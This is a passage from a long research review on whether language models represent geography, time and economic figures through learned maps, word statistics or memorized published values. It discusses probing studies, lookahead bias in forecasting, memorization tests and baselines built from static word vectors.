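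With twelve months there are more waves, but the slowest pair still gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues found it both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model. Years lie on a line with two ends, so their slowest waves trace an open curve, and faster waves add ripples. For years, they found that association fades roughly exponentially with distance. In that case a wave of frequency $k$ has the size

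$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the association reaches. Size falls as frequency rises, so the slowest waves dominate the vectors.

Representing places takes waves in two directions, which bend the map into a curved sheet. The 48 contiguous US states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically for an imaginary text in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, much like the patterns in real word embeddings and in a language model. The researchers judged this agreement mainly from maps of the patterns, so it is weaker evidence than the match for months.

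### Why a linear probe can read off a coordinate

A wave is not a coordinate, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate one, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. Suppose many items lie evenly around a ring, and the probe has to recover their positions, numbered from −1 to 1. With the $N$ slowest waves of the useful kind, the best possible probe reaches

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

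One wave is enough for an $R^2$ of 0.61, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. A high score therefore requires only the coarse part of the pattern. Fine detail depends on the faster waves, which are weaker and missing from short vectors. Accuracy improves more slowly in two dimensions, where halving the squared error takes about four times as many directions under Karkada and colleagues' bound. This is consistent with results from probes on real models, which explain most of the variance in coordinates but still have errors of hundreds of kilometers.

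The theory can also explain how vectors capture a relation between two words that never appear together, because each word's co-occurrences with other words carry information about it. This answers the objection that most pairs of small towns never appear together in any text. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia table and recomputed the vectors. The months, excluding May because it is also an ordinary verb, still formed a circle in the right order because of their co-occurrences with other words. "Ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August, and a handful of such strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while number words such as "seven" did not help.

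To explain this, they treat the time of year $t$ as a hidden variable that influences many words at once. If word $i$ is most common around time $t_i$, its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left[1 + g(t - t_i)\right]$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year, the association between any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between their times, which is the symmetry that the theory assumed. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes them.

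Avery, Goldstone and Jones came to a different conclusion about cities in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*. When they controlled which words occurred together, standard methods could reproduce a map only if the cities' names co-occurred directly. A model that stored individual instances of text could do it without direct co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues argue that their explanation should extend to geography, but their deletion test covered only months, which have an unusually rich supporting vocabulary. It is still unclear how much indirect evidence a model would need to map obscure towns.

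### From a ring to the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. One test used the chords in 371 Bach chorales. How often two chords co-occur stays roughly the same when both move up by the same interval. The theory predicts that the chords will form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, and the learned vectors matched this prediction almost perfectly.

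For the sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation. If the association between two celestial objects depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on a sphere. There are three of degree 1, five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3, and the patterns get finer as the degree rises. The three of degree 1 are the $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in language models. The new prediction is that the models also contain the finer patterns.

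Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the hidden states that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the first four directions were mostly of degree 1 and the next four mostly of degree 2, followed by patterns of degree 3. Five of the seven models showed this order. The extra direction in the first group came largely from a difference between stars and constellations. Within the first four directions, the best-fitting sphere matched the true sky with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. But the symmetry is approximate, because the angle between two objects accounted for only about half of the variation in how similar their hidden states were.

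This confirms the predicted shape but doesn't show where it came from. Spherical harmonics appear whenever similarity depends on angle, as it also would in a model that had built a real map of the sky. The result supports the word-statistics view only if the same pattern is present in text.

The evidence is thinner for celestial objects. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, their positions were unrelated to how often their names occurred together (a correlation of 0.01), because names such as Leo and Cancer usually mean something else. Storan and colleagues then examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was already significantly correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects. About one of the 24 would have passed this test by chance. Vectors from the four books matched the objects' positions on the sphere with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22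 when the objects were shuffled.

However, the harmonics of degree 1 encode the cosine of the angle, so choosing the books this way made a good match likely. The harmonics of degree 2 are a fairer test. With only 131,000 words of text, they scored 0.39, narrowly beating the 0.35 that 95% of shuffled versions fell below. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind produced a match as good as the language model's. The training data for a model of that size could well include that many star guides, though nobody has checked.

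The Wikipedia result also limits what static vectors can explain. Counts pooled over general text contained no sky map, yet the models produced one when the prompt mentioned star atlases. If the map comes from word statistics, the models must distinguish the astronomical uses of "Leo" from the others. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Their theory does not cover this use of context.

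### Is a map learned from word statistics still a map?

Even if the theory were right in every detail, it would explain how a network gets a map from text, not show that the network has no map. Surveyors used to map whole countries by measuring angles between hilltops, and the results were still maps. Karkada and colleagues' explanation also supports the view that models encode real-world relations. In their account, the real time of year influences which seasonal words occur together, and the learned vectors recover the time of year. They describe models that arrange colors in a wheel as having "a form of perceptual grounding". They also point out that grid cells, neurons that encode an animal's position in space, fire in patterns that resemble a sum of a few waves. This means that a code made of waves can still be a map.

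The strongest claims for word statistics face the same difficulty. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue that forming a geographical map does not strictly require spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory. If that is true of people's mental maps, a language model's map can't be dismissed for lacking spatial computation.

Feuerstein and colleagues expect mentions of events, topics and monuments to place a text in time and space. Barenholtz proposes a similar mechanism, but they draw opposite conclusions. Feuerstein and colleagues take the resulting order as a sign of representations that reflect the real world. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models. He says he can't fully tell from his comparisons whether language models outperform static vectors because of richer word associations or something different in kind.

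Part of the disagreement is about what counts as word statistics. If the term covers every regularity in text, the view can't be wrong, because these models learn from nothing else. The view becomes testable when the term means something limited, such as one vector per name or a table of pairs. The dispute is then about how much finer the model's arrangement is than one based on those statistics. Barenholtz's standard is that a map should order towns correctly within a country and place distant countries correctly relative to each other.

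A good test would use places whose names often appear with words that suggest the wrong location. Réunion is an island in the Indian Ocean, but it is part of France and shares its school system, courts and currency. A model that relies on word statistics should therefore place it too close to Paris, while a model with an internal map should place it near Mauritius. A correct placement would not be decisive, however, because texts about Réunion also mention cyclones and Mauritius, and a model that gave those words enough weight would get the location right without a map.

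The two sides also disagree about whether a model could use the arrangement to compare the positions of two obscure towns, or would have to rely on what the words around their names suggest.

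## The case that models recall published values and outcomes

A model can encode a county's unemployment rate without a map or word statistics if its training data states the rate. Most of the figures in the probing studies are public, and many were on government websites for years before the models' training ended. The evidence for recall comes mainly from economics, where researchers want to forecast with language models and worry that the models have already learned the outcomes.

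### Lookahead bias

OpenAI's GPT-4o has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so a researcher who asks it to forecast share prices in 2019 may get back the actual prices. Counting those as successful predictions would be lookahead bias.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the bias through the part of an outcome that nobody could have foreseen. They write the outcome as $Y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the best prediction from the information available at the time and $\varepsilon$ is the rest. No honest forecast can correlate with $\varepsilon$, so if a model's forecast $\hat{\mu}$ has

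$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mu}, \varepsilon) \neq 0$$

then it must have drawn on later information.

Testing for recall requires unpredictable events. Sarkar and Vafa gave a language model transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and asked it what risks each company faced in 2020. The calls took place from September to November 2019, before the name "COVID-19" existed, but the name appeared in 6.8% of the answers. A model also picked the winner from candidates' biographies 70% to 80% of the time in US House races with margins of 0.5% to 2%.

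Forecasts of future events do not have this problem. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and stale. Its simulated forecasts for earlier periods, however, were about as good as existing benchmarks.

Lookahead bias can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. For example, a model trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might label a hopeful 2007 article about housing as negative.

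### Why accuracy cannot separate skill from recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that once a model's training data contains an outcome, its answers can't show whether it could have predicted that outcome. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model trained on everything up to its cutoff, and $\theta_t$ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to an earlier date $t$. Let $\delta_\theta(Q,P)$ be the answer that the weights $\theta$ give to a question $Q$ with extra instructions $P$, such as "use only data before 2010". The researcher wants to know

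$$Y_t^{\star} = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q, \varnothing)$$

which is the answer of a model that never had the later text, but can only observe $\delta_\theta(Q,P)$.

The argument has three premises. First, instructions can change a model's answer but not its weights. Second, for every possible answer, some weights would produce it. Third, the researcher knows nothing about how the instructed model's answer relates to the answer $\theta_t$ would give.

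If the instructed model correctly answers that growth went up, the instruction may have worked, and $\theta_t$ would have given the same answer. Or $\theta_t$ may have answered "down", and the actual model retrieved the outcome. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because the model may be imitating what people expected at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the observed answers provide "zero information" about $Y_t^{\star}$.

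The proof depends mostly on its third premise, which is a very strong assumption. If researchers can't assume anything about how the two sets of weights are related, even one irrelevant document from after date $t$ would make $Y_t^{\star}$ unknowable. The proof shows that skill and recall are both possible, but not that they are equally likely. Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves weigh the likelihoods when they treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign that an instruction has failed. Other researchers avoid the problem by adding assumptions, as Gao, Jiang and Yan do in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), or by training models only on text from before a given date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026).

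Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff can help test for memorization, but there is usually little data from after the cutoff. An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 17 monthly cases and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 12 percentage points. If memorization raised accuracy before the cutoff by 10 points, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in five.

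Lopez-Lira and colleagues wrote their argument for forecasts, but a version of it applies to probes. The counterpart of $\theta_t$ is the weights a model would have if its training data lacked every document that states a county's rate of overdue mortgages. We can't tell from a probe's accuracy on the actual model how accurate it would be with those weights, so we can't conclude from that accuracy alone that the model inferred the rate.

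The argument doesn't affect the more modest claim that hidden states contain information missing from the text output, since that can be true of memorized figures too. Probing studies also cover thousands of entities, so researchers can check whether the errors follow the pattern that recall would produce, which they can't do with a single forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting a model's internals could help settle such questions. But a linear probe shows only that a figure can be read from the hidden states, not which documents it came from.

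### Index levels and share prices

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured recall directly by giving GPT-4o only the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. For dates after the cutoff, they told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, presumably so that it would answer. The table gives the average size of its errors.

| Quantity | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
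| S&P 500 index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, first estimate | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Share prices, largest fifth of companies | 3.16% | 27.32% |
| Share prices, middle fifth | 6.45% | 39.18% |
| Share prices, smallest fifth | 15.24% | 97.83% |

The first four rows start in 1990, and the share prices start in 2014. GPT-4o recalled the prices of large companies much better than those of small ones, as one would expect if recall depends on how often a figure appears in the training data.

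GPT-4o can closely estimate the S&P 500's close from recent prices without recalling it, because the index moves little in a day. When the prompt included the two previous closes, its error for dates after the training cutoff was only 0.64%. The stronger evidence of recall is that it was just as accurate for dates before the cutoff without any recent prices, and that its values moved in the right direction on 81% of days.

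Some of the larger errors may also reflect recall. From 1990 to 2023, GPT-4o's average error was 36% for Apple's share price, 27% for Microsoft's and 24% for Nvidia's, but only 0.4% for Meta's since its listing in 2012. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the model retains older data less well. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia split their shares several times in this period and Meta did not, so the model may have been recalling the original prices, which data providers later adjusted for the splits.

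When the prompt included a share's two previous month-end prices, GPT-4o got the direction of the next move right about three quarters of the time, both before and after its training cutoff. Recall is hard to square with the result after the cutoff, and forecasting skill that good would be remarkable, so there may be a flaw in how the test scored direction.

In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) found similar recall in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7's figures for the US stock market's monthly return above the risk-free rate had a correlation of 0.99 with the published figures, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point of them. For five less famous series from the same public data library, no model tested came within that margin more than 15% of the time.

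Kotawala also showed how recall can affect a measure that looks unrelated to it. Given only a date, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the mood of the stock market that month, and its ratings correlated at 0.74 with actual returns. After Kotawala removed the part of the ratings that the model's own recalled returns could explain, the correlation fell to 0.02.

### Pretended cutoffs and masked names

Researchers often try to prevent recall by telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on GDP growth, using the end of 2010 as the pretend cutoff. GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% of quarters after it. Its accuracy was 40% for the few quarters after its real cutoff.

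However, this prompt only stated in the system message (background instructions given before the user's message) that the model's knowledge ended in 2010, without asking it to ignore anything. When the user's message told the model to restrict itself to what it knew up to the end of 2010, GPT-4o declined to answer for 32 of the 50 later quarters and answered 67% of the rest correctly. The same weights produced nearly perfect answers under the system-message prompt, so GPT-4o still held the growth figures but did not report them. This is a simple example of latent knowledge.

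Instructing GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after the previous day barely reduced its accuracy on the S&P 500. Its average error was 0.81% with the instruction and 0.61% without it.

The wording of the question mattered more. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closes and asked for a "forecast" instead of the value, the share of days on which it got the direction right fell to 49%, even for days before the cutoff. They conclude that any test of memorization gives only a lower bound, since a model may recall a figure in response to one prompt but not another.

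Another common precaution is to mask the names in a text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had a language model replace the names, places, dates and numbers in the opening statements of earnings calls with placeholders, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It was right for 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones. It identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from a statement that mentioned little more than a retail division, design centers, delayed shipments and a change in tax law.

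Masking worked better on shorter texts. GPT-4o named the right company for 7.5% of single masked headlines about the largest tenth of companies. That is five times better than random guessing, but only slightly better than the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines.

A model can identify a company from a masked text it hasn't memorized. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues grouped a company's masked headlines by month, GPT-4o identified the company in 21% of the groups from before its training cutoff and 29% of the 133 groups from after it. Its training data can't have contained the later headlines, so it evidently recognized those companies from general knowledge about them. Masking can therefore fail even on new text, because a model that recognizes the company can also draw on what it has memorized about it.

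### Inflation from a vector that does not contain it

The experiment closest to a probing study used embeddings, vectors that a model computes to represent whole texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (a separate model from GPT-4o) unfinished sentences that named a date and a series but stopped before the value, such as one about the first estimate of US GDP growth for the last quarter of 2020. They fitted a ridge regression from the vectors to the true values over five years, used it to predict the next month or quarter, and then moved the window forward. They reasoned that if the vectors contained no information about the series, the regression would do no better than a five-year moving average. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values.

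| Series | Sentence with date and series | Date only | Sentences in shuffled order | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.333 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.301 | 0.385 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| GDP growth | −0.114 | −0.124 | 0.001 | −0.074 |

The results for inflation and unemployment are less impressive than they look, because a vector for a date alone, with no mention of any series, did almost as well (second column). Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the model associates dates with the economic conditions of the time. A simpler explanation is that vectors for neighboring months are similar, so the regression predicts a value close to the most recent ones it trained on. The model would then need to represent the order of dates but nothing about the economy. Shuffling the vectors destroys that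 order, so the drop in the third column fits both explanations.

A better benchmark would be to repeat the last known value, which the regression always had in its training window. If a series has a standard deviation of $s$ and a typical (root-mean-square) monthly change of $m$, the correlation between each value and the one before it is roughly

$$r \approx 1 - \frac{m^2}{2s^2}$$

Lopez-Lira and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.62 points for inflation and 1.75 for unemployment. Given that spread, repeating last month's value would do at least as well as the vectors if the typical monthly change was no more than 0.75 points for inflation and 0.67 for unemployment. The changes were very probably within those limits. Annual inflation seldom changes by that much in a month, and unemployment usually moves by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The jump in unemployment of about ten points in April 2020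 raises its typical change to roughly 0.6, but the correlation between one month's rate and the next is still about 0.94.

The differences between the series also suggest that the regression was extrapolating. Inflation, unemployment and Treasury yields change slowly, so recent values predict the next one well. GDP growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, and the vectors failed to predict it, although GPT-4o could recall it to within 0.15 points. Even all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny open embedding model that is unlikely to have memorized monthly statistics, reached correlations of 0.818 for inflation and 0.869 for unemployment. If memory were responsible, accuracy should drop for months after the embedding model's cutoff, but the published correlations pool all months up to December 2024, so they can't show whether it did.

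In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues used software that reconstructs a sentence from its vector. Some sentences gave the S&P 500's true value on a date, and others paired true values with the wrong dates. In the most favorable format, the software recovered 74% of the true sentences and 50% of the others. This is better evidence that vectors reflect memorized pairs of dates and values. However, the difference mostly disappeared when the software searched more widely, and there was no consistent difference for inflation.

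### Memory that written answers miss

Kotawala offers stronger evidence that a model can store a figure without being able to write it. He invented a monthly series of 480 random numbers and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on text that mentioned each number and its date once, five times or twenty times. Because the numbers were random, the model could only know them by memorizing them.

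After five mentions, the model's written answers had almost no correlation with the true numbers (0.035 on average over four training runs). But when Kotawala compared the probabilities the model gave to several candidate numbers, the true one ranked highest 67% of the time, against 20% by chance. When it didn't, a neighboring month's number usually did. After twenty mentions, the model wrote the exact number for all 30 months tested.

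The experiment fine-tuned a small model instead of training a large one from scratch, and it compared probabilities instead of fitting a probe. It still shows that recall alone can produce a model that encodes more information than its answers contain.

A large commercial model can also blur the values it recalls. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US economic statistics back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the short-term swings in GDP growth. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of growth and later revise it, and the model gave a blend of the two regardless of which one it was asked for. Crane and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that figures for later quarters influenced its answers.

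### The objection to the county and firm findings

The same objection applies to the county and company study. Buckmann and colleagues used only public statistics from before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, publishes even the rates of overdue mortgages, on which the probe did much better than the text output. Llama gave the exact populations of many counties, so it must have memorized at least some figures of this kind.

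Defenders of the study can reply that its results don't look like recall. The probe's advantage was greatest on rare statistics, which a model is least likely to have memorized, and its estimates did not reproduce exact values.

Kotawala's experiment weakens the first part of this reply. Figures the model had seen twenty times appeared in its written answers, as populations do in Llama's, but figures it had seen five times showed up only in its internal probabilities. If mortgage figures are in this intermediate range, a probe should have its largest advantage on them, even if Llama has inferred nothing.

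The second part of the reply is even weaker. Llama could write the exact population of many counties, yet the probe on its hidden states gave only approximate populations. Ridge regression smooths its estimates, so a probe could also give only approximate values for other memorized figures.

The probe might also have relied on memorized figures for other statistics. Governments publish poverty rates, incomes and unemployment for every county, and counties that do badly on these measures tend to have more overdue mortgages. Such figures would need to explain only about half of the variation in the counties' ranks to match the probe's rank correlation of 0.70 ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). Some of them would probably have to come from outside the dataset, because hidden states improved the estimates of missing figures even when the county's other statistics were available. The same statistic from an earlier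 year would be especially useful, since a county with many overdue mortgages in 2016 probably still had many in 2019.

This version of the objection is more plausible than the idea that the probe reads off a stored copy, but it is also compatible with the model doing some inference. If Llama has memorized only a county's poverty rate and income, the county's rate of overdue mortgages has to be inferred from them. The probe could learn to do this from its labels, in which case the model has contributed only recall. But if the hidden state already combines these figures into an estimate, the model has done some of the inference itself. We can't tell which is happening from the probe's accuracy alone.

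Testing the probe on figures from after the cutoff would help less than it does for share returns, because counties' rankings change slowly. An old figure the model memorized could still give a good estimate years later. Unpublished figures with no published counterpart from earlier years would be a better test. Buckmann and colleagues suggest trying proprietary data, which are less likely to be in the models' training data, but they did not try this themselves.

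## How much internal states add to names and word statistics

A probe on Llama-2 7B explains 88% of the variance in the positions of places around the world. Any of the three explanations could account for a score that high, and so could the names alone, because a regression can learn from labelled examples that places ending in "-ville" tend to be in France or the United States. To find out what the model contributes, researchers have to fit the same kind of probe to inputs that never went through the model and compare the scores. The comparison within countries matters most, because the word-statistics view already predicts that the model will be better at finding the right country.

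### Control tasks

An earlier remedy dealt with a different worry, that the probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. ELMo can't encode tags that the researchers made up, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They called this a control task and defined

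$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe of ELMo's internal states predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random tags with 71.2%, a gap (called selectivity) of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it learned random tags almost as well.

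*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task is a pure memorizer, which guesses the most frequent tag for any word it has not seen. This is a bigger problem with place names because the test names are all new to the probe. Memorizing the training names barely helps, so a probe trained on shuffled coordinates will do badly whatever its input.

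Static word vectors can therefore pass the test as easily as a language model. In one task in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, the probe had to predict whether two countries share a border. Selectivity was 36 points for word2vec and between 30 and 37 for the five language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. By that standard word2vec encodes borders too, so the control can't show whether a language model adds anything to word statistics.

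### The same probe on word vectors

Barenholtz made the missing comparison by replacing the hidden states in Gurnee and Tegmark's test with static vectors. He kept their 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, their division into training and test names, and their ridge regression. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the method. The published scores for Llama-2 models are 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

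Part of this gap comes from shared names rather than geography. San José in California and San José in Costa Rica get the same average because their names consist of the same words. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table covers only test items that have such a vector.

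| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, the article's own vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
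| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Both kinds of Wikipedia2Vec vector come from the same text and training, so the difference between them, 0.13 to 0.18 in R² for coordinates, shows how much it helps to know which place a name refers to. With that information, static vectors roughly match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates. Llama-2 is still clearly better on places, with a median error less than a third of the static vectors' error.

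The article vectors have advantages over Llama-2, though. Llama-2 has to identify which San José is meant from the name alone, while each article vector already belongs to a specific place. Gurnee and Tegmark also selected the place names by matching them to Wikipedia articles and dropping those with few page views. And a town's article usually links to its district, region and country, so a vector fitted to these links reflects how editors deliberately connected the articles, as well as which words appear near the name. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can produce such scores once the right entity is known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

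The averaged word vectors, by contrast, underestimate how much word statistics can explain, since richer statistics of the same kind would probably score higher. Judging by the two baselines, word statistics could account for somewhere between half and four fifths of the variance in coordinates.

Barenholtz also ruled out two simple explanations for the language models' higher scores. Reducing Llama-2 7B's hidden states from 4,096 numbers to 300 principal components, the same size as the static vectors, left R² at 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude. Having all the tokens of a name together also helps little. The average of the vectors that Llama-2 looks up for these tokens, before any layer has processed them, scored 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as static word vectors, so most of the improvement comes from the layers' processing of the name.

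Subtracting a baseline's score from a hidden state's score can understate what the hidden state adds, because the baseline may contain information that the hidden state lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes fitting one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and hidden state together, then measuring how much the second improves on the first. This method would suit the probes on politicians, whose rank correlation with voting records was about the same as that of a party label. Subtracting the two correlations would suggest that the probes add nothing, although they apparently contain some information about who is moderate within each party.

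For places, the two methods give nearly the same result. Adding static word vectors to Llama-2's hidden states raised R² by at most 0.01, so the hidden states already contain almost everything about location that a linear probe can get from the word vectors. Their gain over GloVe is therefore the full difference between the scores on the names that GloVe covers, about 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude.

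### The right country, or the right place within it

Barenholtz shows that country information alone, without a detailed map, could account for an increase of 0.4 in R². He predicted each test place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country. This method scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe on a language model. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so R² reveals very little about whether a model encodes which French towns are in the north.

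To measure accuracy within countries separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores zero on this test. Llama-2 7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Llama-2 is clearly better than GloVe's word vectors, but its latitude score accounts for only 12% of the variation in latitude within countries ($0.35^2 \approx 0.12$), or about half a percent of all variation in latitude.

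Placing locations in the wrong country lowers the accuracy of Llama-2's predictions far more than this local detail raises it. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this discarded all the local detail.

These results fit the word-statistics view well, since places in one country share much of their vocabulary. In word2vec, two cities in the same country have an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries, according to *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*

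But a probe fitted to the whole world is bad at finding local geography, because the regression minimizes total error, and nearly all of that depends on telling countries apart. Barenholtz therefore subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² necessarily fell to almost zero, because places vary so little in location within countries. But the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2's hidden states evidently contain much more local geography than the original probe extracted.

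Barenholtz then removed whatever static word vectors could predict beyond the country. This lowered the correlations to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed a random part of the same size. Word statistics therefore explain some of the local order, but measured by squared correlation, about three quarters of it remains for latitude and a little over half for longitude. This is the best evidence in his study that the model contains more than the word vectors do.

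The within-country correlation has two weaknesses as evidence for a map. First, the test removed only the contribution of static vectors for the words in a name. The article vectors order places within countries better than GloVe does (0.25 against 0.07 for latitude on the items they cover), so removing their contribution might leave a smaller correlation. Second, the correlation pools all countries, and large ones count most because their places lie farthest from the national average. A model that encoded only which state an American town is in would do well, and that is the same kind of achievement as sorting places into countries.

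For historical figures, Barenholtz used centuries instead of countries. Knowing the century predicts the year of death with an R² of 1.00 after rounding, but only because a century is a range of years of death. The figures span almost 2,800 years, so placing them all in the right century would already be a very good timeline. No input ordered people well within a century, with correlations of 0.14 at most, which is unsurprising for a probe that is typically 95 years off. The dates are therefore weaker evidence than the places on whether the model's advantage is only coarse sorting.

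### Whole continents and periods held out

When Gurnee and Tegmark held out single countries, the probe could still learn from neighboring ones. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and the probe failed with every input. Across all held-out places, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. With Llama-2, the median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world.

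If hidden states contained latitude and longitude as two simple gradients covering the globe, a probe should have done much better. The result is weaker evidence against maps of other kinds. Without the Americas, the training places include almost no far-western longitudes, so the regression has to extrapolate far beyond its examples. A linear probe would fail at this if the model's arrangement were curved, as in the wave patterns Karkada and colleagues derive and in the sphere of stars. For Africa, which lies between other continents in longitude, Llama-2's median error was 17 degrees, compared with 33 for GloVe. But Llama-2's lead wasn't consistent. In the Americas, for example, GloVe's latitude error was smaller, at 19 degrees against 27.

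Periods are easier to hold out because time is linear. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five consecutive blocks by year of death and held out one block at a time. For the three middle blocks, the probe had training examples from both earlier and later periods. Llama-2's median errors on these blocks were 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 174, 156 and 183 for GloVe.

Over all five blocks, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors. The article vectors had almost matched Llama-2 on the random split, where test and training names came from the same centuries, but they did worst on unfamiliar periods. The two therefore arrange time differently, in a way that favors Llama-2 and was not visible on the random split. Even for Llama-2, though, most of the variance remains unexplained.

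### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a common scale for such comparisons. Let $T$ be the quantity that the probe predicts, $O$ some simple inputs that the researcher chooses, and $I$ the full input to the model. The floor and the ceiling are the best values of R² that anyone could reach from each:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

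The gap between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe on the hidden states recovers is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

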